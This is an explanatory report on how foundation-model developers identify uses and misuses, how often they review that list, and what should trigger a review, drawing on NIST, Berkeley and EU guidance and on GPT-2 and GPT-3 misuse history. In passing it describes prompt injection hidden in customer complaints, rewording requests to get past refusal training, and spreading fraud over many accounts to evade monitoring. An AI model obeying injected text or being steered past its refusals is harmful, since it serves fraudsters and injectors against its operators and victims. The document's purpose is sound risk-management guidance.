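# Use-case and misuse-case identification for foundation models: how often to review it and what should trigger a review

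## What is being identified, and where the annual review rule comes from

Use-case and misuse-case identification means listing the ways people may use an AI model, including harmful ones, so that its developer can assess each and decide how to respond. The practice began in software engineering, where designers listed what a customer should be able to do with a program and, later, what an attacker might try to do with it. This is harder for foundation models because nobody can specify all their uses in advance. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore advise developers to revisit the list at planned milestones or at least once a year.

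A foundation model, also called a general-purpose AI model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from earlier academic work and distinguishes general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones, such as a program that only recognises voices. The developer of a voice recogniser can state its purpose in a sentence, but one company may turn a foundation model into a customer-service assistant and another into a coding tool, while members of the public type whatever they like into a chat window.

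The developer can still write down its intentions, but "intended purpose" is a term from product safety law, and the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) observed in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that it fits general-purpose systems awkwardly. Bertuzzi also noted that some providers were already trying to limit their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. People may still use the model in those ways, so the excluded uses belong on the list.

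### Intended uses, other uses and misuses

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose (point 12) as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider states them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse (point 13) as use "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition of misuse does not require harm or malice.

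White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for leaving open whether the provider, the deployer or a third party sets the intended purpose. Point 13 does leave this open when read alone, but point 12 names the provider. The criticism still partly applies because several providers can build on one model. For example, a firm that builds a letter-writing product on another company's model is the provider of that product and has its own purpose for it. Both definitions also refer to an AI *system*, whereas the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI *model* as something that can go into many systems. The definitions therefore fit a finished chatbot better than the model behind it.

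The Berkeley vocabulary predates the final Act and draws different distinctions. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) defines a misuse case, or "abuse case", as a way that an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or by accident. It groups accident and malice together because one safeguard often works against both. For example, a check that rejects malformed input stops an attacker and also catches an honest mistake. Teams may treat accidents separately, provided that they cover both.

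Besides misuse, the same guidance has a category for other potentially beneficial uses. It covers uses the developer might pursue and uses customers might attempt whether or not the developer does.

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot and documents it as a tool for drafting letters and emails. A tenant who uses it to write a complaint to a landlord is using it as intended. A widower who talks to it about his wife's death is using it in a way the company did not plan, and he may well benefit. In Berkeley terms, this is another potentially beneficial use, and it is worth assessing because a more sensitive application can change the overall risk of a system whose original purpose looked harmless. In the Act's terms, the same conversation is reasonably foreseeable misuse if it is predictable, because the provider's documents describe something else. A fraudster who has the chatbot write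 letters in a bank's name is misusing it under either definition.

The Berkeley definition, from Barrett and colleagues, is broadest in its treatment of accidents. If the tenant's letter cites a legal deadline that the chatbot invented, and the tenant sends it unchecked, harm may follow even though the tenant is an intended user doing the intended thing. The Berkeley definition can count this as accidental misuse. Under the Act, the classification would depend on whether the provider's instructions made checking a condition of use. Similarly, if the widower came to rely on the chatbot in a crisis instead of calling for help, the developer would need a misuse entry beside the beneficial one. A use and misuse register, the maintained list of cases and the decisions taken on each, will often hold two entries for what looks like a single activity.

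### From misuse cases in software to AI

In software engineering, a use case describes something a user wants to do with a system, such as booking a seat. Sindre and Opdahl introduced the inverse, the misuse case, in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases* (2000). They explained their motive in a companion paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*: use cases worked well for describing what a system should do but gave less support for requirements such as security, and online and mobile commerce were making such requirements more important. John McDermott and Chris Fox had already been drawing what they called abuse cases, in separate diagrams.

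Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology illustrate the method with a car. "Drive the car" is a use case, and the driver is its actor. "Steal the car" is a misuse case, which the analyst draws in inverted colours and assigns to a thief. It *threatens* the use case, meaning that a successful theft would make the system less able to serve the driver. The designer adds a use case, locking the car, that *mitigates* the threat. The thief then shorts the ignition, and the designer responds with a lock on the transmission. The slides compare this to chess, where the best move is to find and counter the opponent's best move.

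In the car example, the misuse always threatens the system itself. This is not always true for AI. When the fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters in a bank's name, the chatbot is working normally and the victim is somebody else. In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues therefore ask teams to record for every misuse case whether an adversary would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack something or someone else. For a model that can write persuasive text and working code, the second category includes many misuses that a designer of web shops never had to list.

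The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for web developers, had instructions for identifying and ranking abuse cases. Barrett and colleagues cite these as an example of the level of detail they wanted, but warn that AI teams will have to adapt them, for instance by starting from a catalogue of attacks on AI instead of OWASP's list of common web risks. OpenAI was early among AI companies in identifying misuse cases. Its 2019 announcement of the language model GPT-2 set out several categories of potential misuse, which, according to Barrett and colleagues' 2025 profile, apparently informed its later decisions about which applications of GPT-3 to disallow.

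### The wording of the rule

The Berkeley group wrote the 2022 guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then writing its AI Risk Management Framework, and drafted passages that NIST could adopt. Part of the aim was to catch important risks early, because reducing them is cheaper and more feasible before a specific product is on the market. The February 2023 revision already contains the full timing rule.

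The rule reappears almost word for word in version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, which came out in January 2025. There, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to do the following:

- identify potential use cases early in the model's life, at minimum while planning and designing it;
- identify misuse cases during every major stage, from planning and data collection through design, training, testing, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning;
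- revisit both when the project reaches a planned milestone or "at periodic intervals (e.g., at least annually)", depending on which of the two arrives sooner.

A milestone reached before the year is out thus brings the review forward. Shortening the rule to "review annually" drops the milestones and the "e.g.", which makes the year an example of a suitable interval. Neither version of the passage explains why the interval is twelve months rather than six or eighteen. Alongside the rule, the authors recommend planning for continuous additions, based on what downstream developers and users discover and on monitoring for misuse through the model's API. A year is therefore the longest gap they suggest between deliberate reviews, and they expect new entries in the meantime.

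The 2022 guidance put the annual review rule under "Map", the function of NIST's framework that deals with identifying risks in context. The profile moves the rule to Govern 1.5, which deals with monitoring and periodic review. It keeps the identification task under Map 1.1, where developers are to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, along with their potential impacts.

NIST's text for that heading contains no timetable. In the *AI RMF Core* (2023), Govern 1.5 calls for organisations to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of "the risk management process and its outcomes", and to assign responsibilities, "including determining the frequency of periodic review". Elsewhere in the same text, NIST expects users of the framework to keep mapping risks as context and capabilities evolve, again without giving an interval. NIST left each organisation to choose a frequency.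 The Berkeley authors suggested one and applied it to a narrower task, the identification of uses and misuses.

The profile marks certain steps as high priority and treats them as the minimum for anyone who follows it. These include Map 1.1 and the advice to check or update the high-priority steps at every go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment. Govern 1.5, the source of the annual interval, is not marked as high priority. A developer could therefore meet the profile's minimum by rechecking its list at each go/no-go decision, without scheduling an annual review.

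### Standing and current version

All of this guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes itself that way, and the Berkeley team presents its profile as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have incentives to follow and that regulators may consider when they write binding rules. For example, Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an insurer or a court might expect a developer in a high-stakes setting to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. In the Tech Policy Press article *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the Berkeley team called on policymakers to make such standards mandatory for developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act is binding law, but the definitions in its Article 3 don't set a date for review.

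Version 1.1 appears to be the latest edition of the profile as of December 2026. The preprint record for the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025) shows a single version, submitted in June 2025. The authors had spoken of updating their guidance annually, and CITRIS, a University of California research institute, called version 1.1 the first of these updates in its announcement *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Almost two years later, a second does not appear to have been released. The same Berkeley centre did publish a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

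NIST is also revising its framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision could change the wording or numbering of Govern 1.5.

### Three things a review can reopen

"We review this every year" means little until one knows what "this" is. A developer may have at least three different things in mind.

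One is the register. An entry for the chatbot example might describe letters that impersonate a bank, note that the misuse is deliberate and harms third parties, and record that the usage policy forbids it. Reviewing the register means checking for missing, wrong or obsolete entries.

A model's risk assessment is a judgement of how much such entries matter. The European Commission's text of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and both can change while the list stays the same. If a new version of the chatbot writes far more convincing bank letters, the assessment needs revising even though the register entry does not.

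The company's safety framework is even more general. It is the developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across its models, and it typically includes which dangers to test for and what level of risk is unacceptable. Ordinary letter fraud may fall below its threshold and never appear in it.

Barrett and colleagues treat these objects differently in the profile, although they all appear under one heading. They directly instruct developers to revisit the identification of uses and misuses, but write only that it "can be valuable" to revisit the risk assessment at the same intervals, especially before a developer begins training a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). By their convention, "should" marks a recommendation and "can" marks a possibility, so the annual interval is weaker advice for the assessment than for the list. NIST's sentence at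 the head of the entry concerns the risk management process as a whole, which is the closest of the three to a safety framework, although it covers every kind of risk and not only the severe ones.

A company could therefore rewrite its safety framework every January, publish the new version, and still have no entry anywhere for the widower.

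## How the list of uses and misuses is made

The widower gets an entry only if somebody thinks of him, and the engineers of a letter-writing tool have little reason to. Much of the work of making a register is therefore consulting people who would think of users like him and sources that would mention them.

In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues assume that a team starts with at least one intended use. The team then looks for other beneficial uses and for misuses, records what it finds, and decides what to do about each entry.

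### Searching for uses and for misuses

Developers can look for beneficial uses with ordinary business methods. Barrett and colleagues suggest brainstorming, reading publications about how other AI systems are used, and finding out what competitors do with similar ones. A company that has already assessed its business opportunities may have done much of this work. The methods will probably turn up different uses. Engineers who brainstorm about letters are likely to think of more kinds of letter, whereas looking at what people do with rival chatbots should quickly turn up the widower's use.

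For misuses, the same paper recommends threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, why and how. It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Published catalogues help with both. MITRE ATLAS lists tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, Microsoft has a list of the ways machine-learning systems fail, and an appendix to NIST's guide to risk assessment, like the Berkeley definition of misuse, covers accidents as well as attacks. Catalogues need replacing as systems change. For example, NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy of attacks in November that focuses on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

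A catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes only some of the possible misuses. The Berkeley distinction between attacking the model and using it to attack somebody else affects who has to respond. Suppose a retailer feeds customers' complaints into the chatbot, and one customer adds a line telling it to promise a full refund. This is an attack on the system, and the remedy is to change how the system handles text from outsiders. With the fraudulent bank letters, the system has no fault to repair, so the developer has to look at who is asking and what they do with the result. A fraudster can also do both, by first tricking the chatbot out of refusing and then using it to write the letters.

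For misuses aimed at other people, the 2022 guidance cites examples such as OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. These give a team ideas, but not a systematic list to check its work against. Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to set up an email address, web form or hotline where staff and outsiders can report misuse, and to protect the people who report it.

### Who takes part

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) observe in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that knowledge about an AI system is usually scattered among the people who define the problem, prepare the data, build the application and run it. A company that buys a foundation model often knows even less, because the supplier may not disclose how it trained or tested the model. One person making the list alone is therefore likely to miss a good deal.

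Barrett and colleagues recommend a core group from product development, operations, human-computer interaction, user experience, policy and ethics. Security staff join the group for misuses, and marketing and sales staff join it for beneficial uses. Researchers can explain what the model can and cannot do, while outside stakeholders, or staff who deal with them, can raise concerns early. Dividing security from sales and marketing is sensible, but a company would be unwise to do so strictly, because sales staff may also see signs of misuse. For example, a salesperson may be the first to notice a new customer who wants two hundred accounts and won't say what for.

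Some knowledge exists only outside the company. A bereavement charity, for example, could probably tell the chatbot's developer things about the widower's situation that no employee knows. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to investigate a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups.

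Language models can also suggest entries. Piorkowski and colleagues cite work by Herdel and colleagues on using them to envision the uses and risks of AI. They also cite a system that Wang and colleagues designed and tested, which helps people identify possible risks while writing prompts for a prototype. They considered questionnaires from bodies such as the Inter-Parliamentary Union as well. They judged that none of these aids produces a set of risks that reflects the full context of a use. A tool may suggest within seconds that the chatbot could give bad legal advice, but somebody who knows the product still has to say whether tenants use it that way and whether an existing warning deals with the problem.

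### Three other places to start

The Berkeley procedure starts from uses, whereas *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, starts from what a malicious person could do with the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, wrote it mainly for companies that build foundation models. The document's first objective is to identify misuse risks before development begins.

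The planned model can't be tested before it exists, so the developer studies "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. If a weaker model already poses a risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the planned model. The developer then records how it expects the planned model to differ from the proxies and how uncertain those expectations are.

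The developer uses this forecast to write a list of threat profiles. Each profile describes the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. The Institute advises developers to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and to document why they judged the coverage adequate. Finally, the developer estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, counting only the risk the model adds beyond the tools attackers already have, which the Institute calls the marginal risk.

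The procedure covers only deliberate misuse, so it would miss cases like the tenant who relies on an invented legal deadline. It is also limited to serious harm to public safety or national security, which may exclude ordinary letter fraud. Because it relies on precedent, it may also miss misuses of a new capability that has no counterpart in any deployed model. The Institute's partial remedy is to let experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of the model.

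In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a response to the first draft, the Center for Data Innovation asked the Institute to separate predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. It also asked the Institute to consider misuse that spreads through networks of interacting AI systems, which is hard to fit into a profile built around one attacker and one model.

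NIST AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and invited further comments until 15 March. NIST still listed that version among its current drafts on 2 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final one since. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on a related subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

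Companies that sign the EU code start from types of risk. Its safety chapter deals with systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory does the following:

- it compiles a list of risks that the model could pose, using the types of risk in an appendix to the code and information about the model, similar models, incidents and near misses;
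- it analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list;
- it decides on that basis which systemic risks the model poses;
- it adds the risks that the code itself specifies, whatever its own analysis has shown.

The last step prevents a company from arguing an inconvenient risk off the list.

Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for each risk. Under the heading "cyberattack", for example, a scenario might describe a criminal group that uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software and locks the staff out. The code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. How signatories interpret that word matters a good deal, because they base their later risk modelling on these scenarios.

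The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Even for those companies, the list is much narrower than a register of uses and misuses. A harm that affects people one at a time may never qualify as systemic, and Measure 2.1 does not cover beneficial uses. Signatories must describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, but this description goes in their report to the EU's AI Office, and the code does not make it a step in finding risks.

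Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM start from a single use and ask which risks apply to it, because the same failure can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. A false summary of a film review does the reader little harm, but one of a contract may be expensive. Unlike the Berkeley group, they call a broad domain such as hiring a "use case", and a specific problem within it, such as analysing videos of job interviews, a "use".

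The method was developed using five risks from an IBM catalogue, including hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods, and prompt injection, in which somebody manipulates a model through the text it receives. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, then identified the stage of a project at which each risk could come to light and the conditions under which it might apply. The panel produced fourteen conditions, between one and five for each risk. One was that a malicious user who can prompt a model may be able to force unexpected output from it.

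The authors turned the conditions into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires. The person who defines the use answers the first, and a data scientist answers the second after choosing a model. The third is for when the company puts that model to that use, and covers, for instance, whether the model's licence allows it.

The paper's example is an assistant that answers questions at a visitor centre. The project owner describes the problem and the expected users, and states whether people will type into the system. In this example they will, so prompt injection goes on the list as a potential risk. The data scientist then checks whether the supplier screened the training data for toxic content. If the supplier has published nothing about this, the paper suggests listing toxic output too, because there is no evidence to rule it out, but leaves that choice to the organisation. Reviewers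 later decide which of the potential risks are relevant.

The paper demonstrates the method with five risks and an invented project, so it cannot show how many risks the method would catch in practice. It also leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, because these cannot be tied to any one part of an AI system. A more basic limit is that the method needs a project owner to fill in a questionnaire, which fraudsters would not do.

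A foundation model's developer could apply the method to a few important uses at most. The businesses that build products on the model know their own uses better. This fits Barrett and colleagues' advice in the Berkeley profile that each organisation take responsibility for the tasks on which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the supply chain.

### Two entries in full

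The entries below are invented examples for the letter-writing chatbot. The fields for the actor, the model's contribution and the harm follow the Institute's threat profiles. The access field follows the Institute's advice to identify the minimum level of access at which a misuse succeeds. The remaining fields let a later reviewer see who decided what, when and why.

| Field | Use: drafting customer-service replies | Misuse: fraudulent bank messages at scale |
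|---|---|---|
| Actor | Service staff at a retailer | A small criminal group without special technical skills |
| Access needed | A business account, into which staff paste complaints and order records | Several ordinary consumer accounts |
| Model contribution | Writes a first draft, which an employee reads and sends | Writes, varies and translates messages, and drafts answers to people who reply |
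| Harm | The draft promises a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, or reveals another customer's details | Recipients lose money; the chatbot itself works normally |
| Evidence | Competitors' customers already do this; no test yet of false promises | Reported frauds involving similar chatbots; one internal red-team exercise |
| Decision | Support it, provided that a person reads every draft | Forbid it, and monitor for it before wider release |
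| Owner | Product manager for business accounts | Head of abuse prevention |
| Date | Decided 2 November 2026; review at the next model release or by 2 November 2027, whichever comes first | The same |

The model's contribution is the hardest field to fill in well. For a fraud of this kind, the group needs a list of addresses, a convincing message, a way to send it, a false login page and a bank account to receive the money. The chatbot helps with the message and perhaps with the code for the page, but not with the bank account. The Institute notes that harm to public safety often depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model assists with, and that existing controls elsewhere may matter more. In this example, a bank that checks new accounts carefully might prevent more fraud than the chatbot's developer can.

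A made-up example illustrates marginal risk. Suppose the group sends 10,000 copied messages a week without AI, and 10 recipients pay. With messages tailored by the chatbot, 16 pay. The marginal harm is six victims a week, because the other ten would have lost their money anyway.

If rival chatbots are just as helpful to the group, this chatbot adds no victims when measured against them. Every rival's developer can make the same calculation and also get zero, even though chatbots together account for six victims a week. A developer can avoid this problem by recording two figures, one measured against a world without such models and one against the tools now available.

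The entry for customer service leads to another misuse. Customers write the complaints, so the model receives text from people outside the company, which makes prompt injection a potential risk under the conditions given by Piorkowski and colleagues. A customer could hide an instruction to promise a refund in a complaint, and this misuse needs a separate entry owned by the security team. Working through a harmless use often brings up misuses, which is a good reason to keep both in one register.

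The evidence field can also record that there is no evidence yet. In the profile, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when they cannot measure them. "No test yet" is more useful to the next reviewer than a blank because it shows that the team noticed the question and left it open.

### From an entry to a rule, a test or a safeguard

The simplest outcome is a rule about how the model may be used. In the 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to decide whether any category of use is unacceptable, or risky enough to need special conditions, and to tell the people concerned. Requiring an employee to read every draft is one such condition. The retailer has good reason to comply, since it would otherwise have to deal with the mistaken refunds. A ban on impersonating banks will not deter the fraudster, but it gives the developer clear grounds for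 closing the account.

An entry can also lead to a test. For a customer service entry, the developer might run the chatbot on 500 old complaints and count the draft replies that promise more than the retailer's refund policy allows. If the count is high, having an employee check the drafts may not be enough, because someone with 200 drafts to check will eventually miss a bad one.

Under the Institute's red-teaming advice, fraud testers receive a defined goal, such as producing a hundred different messages in a bank's name, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. Their time and resources should match a real group's as closely as possible, and the developer has to allow for any remaining gap when it interprets the result. The Institute recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying.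 It also suggests that developers document which tasks they used to evaluate each threat profile, which makes it easy to spot a profile that no task covers.

The third outcome is a technical safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, covers five current practices:

- filtering the data before training;
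- adjusting the model after training;
- monitoring its use;
- controlling who has access;
- evaluating the model before release, which informs decisions about the other safeguards.

The report is about extreme misuse, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but a developer can go through the same options for fraud.

Filtering the training data would be a poor choice in this case, because a model would learn to write a fraudulent bank letter from the same polite business letters it needs for learning to answer a retailer's customers. Training the model to refuse would stop people who state their purpose openly, but the Institute warned in 2025 that models with such training often comply once somebody rewords the request. A bank employee may also ask for a letter about a suspicious payment in much the same words as a fraudster.

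Monitoring and access control can use information that is not in the letter. A new account that produces 3,000 versions of the same warning in one night looks different from a bank with a verified business account. The developer could limit how much new accounts can generate, or allow bulk messages only for verified customers. The European Commission's text of the EU code also lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure that signatories can use for systemic risks.

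The Institute recommends that developers gather evidence that any safeguard works before relying on it. In the profile, Barrett and colleagues add that developers should document the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. In the fraud entry, a sentence on why the team rejected data filtering would save the next reviewer from repeating the discussion.

### Grouping an endless list

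The register does not need a line for every use of a foundation model, because one entry can stand for all the uses that call for the same decision. The Institute writes that people can apply such models in domains that the developer never considered, so a complete list of individual uses may be impossible.

Fraudulent messages in the name of a bank, a tax office and a parcel company can share one entry in the register, because they come from the same sort of group using the same sort of account, and the same monitoring would catch them. If fraudsters start to impersonate an electricity supplier, the developer may want to add the example, but it doesn't need to change its decision. The length of the register therefore depends on the number of different responses the developer has to choose between, which is far smaller than the number of possible uses.

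Existing categories can speed up the sorting. In the 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues suggest using the risk levels of the EU AI Act, then still a draft, and a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for classifying AI systems. A legal risk level helps identify which obligations apply but is less useful for judging which safeguard would work, so two uses at the same level may still need separate entries.

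Grouping causes trouble when it hides a difference that matters to the decision. An entry for "fraudulent messages" would also cover a single careful email, in a chief executive's name, to the employee who makes a company's payments. That email could cost more than a thousand messages to bank customers, and a monitor designed to detect large volumes would miss it, so it needs its own entry and a different safeguard. In a similar example from cybersecurity, the Institute says a criminal organisation and a nation state may use automated searches for software flaws in different ways, so they need separate threat profiles.

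Categories of beneficial use can also be too broad. "Summarising documents" covers both film reviews and contracts. "Emotional support" covers talking with a widower on an ordinary evening and during a crisis, when the chatbot should direct him to human help.

A team can check a group by asking, for each field in the entry, whether any two members need different answers. If the difference would change the decision, the team should split the entry. This check covers only uses that somebody has already thought of. The later review estimates how many the list has missed.

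Splitting entries can also hide a weakness they share. Barrett and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on one model, so a single weakness can cause failures in several sectors at once. For example, a register might have separate entries for tenants' letters, a retailer's replies and a clinic's appointment reminders, each with a modest risk of invented dates. If a new version of the model invents dates more often, all three get worse at the same time. To notice this in advance, the team has to sort the register by the model's weaknesses as well as by use.

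## Why a single analysis goes out of date

The fraud entry for the letter-writing chatbot ends with the date 2 November 2026 because the rest of the entry won't stay true indefinitely. By the following spring, the model may write better letters, fraudsters may have changed their methods, and the retailer's staff may be using the chatbot for something nobody planned. The team may also have overlooked something on 2 November. A more careful search would have prevented that mistake, but the team could not have recorded in November something that first happened in March.

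### How each part of an entry goes wrong

A case that the team missed has no entry in the register, so it has no owner and no review date. Rereading the register won't reveal it. Somebody has to search for cases again or notice people using the model that way.

When the model changes, the field for the model's contribution is usually the first to go out of date. In the fraud example, the chatbot helps with the message and perhaps with the false login page. If the developer connects it to a web browser and an email account, it can also collect addresses and send the messages. Further training, or more computing power for each answer, can increase its contribution without any visible new feature. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that more data and computing power, whether used to build a model or to run it, can improve performance, but that neither is a precise guide to what the model will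 be able to do. The evidence field goes out of date at the same time, because the red-team exercise cited there tested the older version.

New uses tend to make the harm and decision fields out of date. The retailer's staff were meant to paste in a complaint and get a draft reply. Suppose they start asking the chatbot which complaints deserve a refund. The staff and their account are the same, but the likely harm is now an unfair refusal. The developer supported the original use on condition that an employee reads every draft, but an employee can't tell whether a refusal is fair just by reading a polite draft.

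Adversaries respond to the measures recorded in the decision field, which changes what belongs in the access field. If the developer watches for new accounts that produce 3,000 messages in a night, the group can open 300 accounts and produce ten from each. Adversaries also extend their methods to new kinds of text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media comments, as an earlier one had tried to do, and also to write long Spanish news articles attacking the United States. Mainstream outlets in Latin America published the articles, and OpenAI had not seen a Chinese actor achieve this before.

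Conditions outside the company can change the harm field even if the model and its users stay the same. If banks begin to delay first payments to unfamiliar accounts, the same 10,000 messages will defraud fewer people. A new rival model affects the marginal risk, because once fraudsters can get equally good letters from a free competitor, the chatbot adds nothing to what they can already do.

A decision based on the analysis can also stop serving its purpose. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. When it released the largest version in November, its researchers accepted that withholding it would no longer stop a motivated actor.

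The owner field goes wrong for a simpler reason, which is that people change jobs.

### What OpenAI expected and what it saw

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, set out OpenAI's early expectations in enough detail for others to check later. It named four beneficial uses: writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It also named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It allowed for other malicious uses that OpenAI "can't yet anticipate".

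The February list of beneficial uses was incomplete within nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recorded people using GPT-2 for code completion, grammar correction, poetry, games and chatbots, and in an experimental system that answered medical questions. The list had included neither programming nor medicine.

The malicious uses, however, had hardly appeared. OpenAI's researchers monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working code. They attributed the talk to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but acknowledged that they could see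 little of what states were doing. They also warned that an easy interface might one day make misuse possible for unskilled people, though they could not predict when.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had a longer list of misuses, including fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. It again found no successful deployments by low- and mid-skill actors. The paper's explanation was that a disinformation bot that makes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. It expected malicious actors to take more interest once models became reliable and easy to steer. Recording that expectation in a register is useful because it tells the next reviewer what to watch for.

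In 2021, researchers were still unsure whether to worry more about low-grade spam written for profit or about disinformation from states (*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*).

A year later, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these misuses, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. It gave two examples, spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

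Spam was on OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses, so OpenAI had foreseen it but underestimated its volume. Racist role-play is closer to a case it missed. The nearest item on the list was abusive content for social media, but people can act out a racist fantasy with a chatbot without posting it anywhere. OpenAI gave no figures for either kind of surprise, so we can't tell which was more common.

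Misjudging the priorities had practical consequences. OpenAI had designed its guidelines and detection work mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. Three years later, the Chinese operation placed its long articles in Latin America, so a team that had deleted its entry for long articles in 2022 would have had to restore it.

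### Old crimes with new tools

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases, all of deliberate misuse, from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in each report, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited the models' ordinary capabilities instead of attacking the models. Most of the attacks on models were research demonstrations, and only two were real-world compromises. The most common goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from content or services (21%) and fraud (18%). These shares come from 249 pairings of a goal with a tactic, so a case that combined several tactics counts more than once. Most of the misuse required very little technical skill.

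Newer counts are larger but do not continue the same series. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) put malicious use at 22% of the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) put malicious actors and misuse at 43% (3,828) of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. The share probably did not double in under two years, because the two papers used different sources. *Whose Risks Count?* took more than two-thirds of its incidents from a monitor that groups news reports automatically. All three counts also depend on what journalists notice, and a faked speech by a politician is more likely to make the news than a pensioner's lost savings.

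Marchal and colleagues point out that impersonation scams, forgery and fake personas are older than generative AI, which made them cheaper and available to more people. This is a good reason to trust a careful first list, because a team that knows the history of fraud already knows most of what fraudsters will try.

The categories in OpenAI's 2019 list still covered most of the text-based misuse in these cases five years later. GPT-2 wrote only text, so the relevant comparison is with the 78 tactic counts in the 2024 paper that involve text. Matching the two lists takes some judgement, but OpenAI's four malicious uses correspond roughly to impersonation, fake personas, falsified evidence and mass-produced content. Those four tactics make up 57 of the 78 counts, or 73%. Infringement of intellectual property is the largest of the rest, with seven.

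It lasted partly because the categories are so wide. "Impersonate others online" covers a forged email, but it also covers one of the 191 cases, in which a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. A safeguard that checks text would not detect the faked video call. Of the 56 counts of impersonation, 49 involved audio or video. A developer that adds voice output to a text model may therefore need to change almost every field of its impersonation entry, even though the entry's name stays the same.

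The early judgement about who would misuse the models did not last as well. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI's researchers did not consider less skilled people an immediate threat, but by 2023 misuse that needed little skill dominated the reported cases. The judgement was sound when they made it, because they had said that better reliability or an easier interface could change it.

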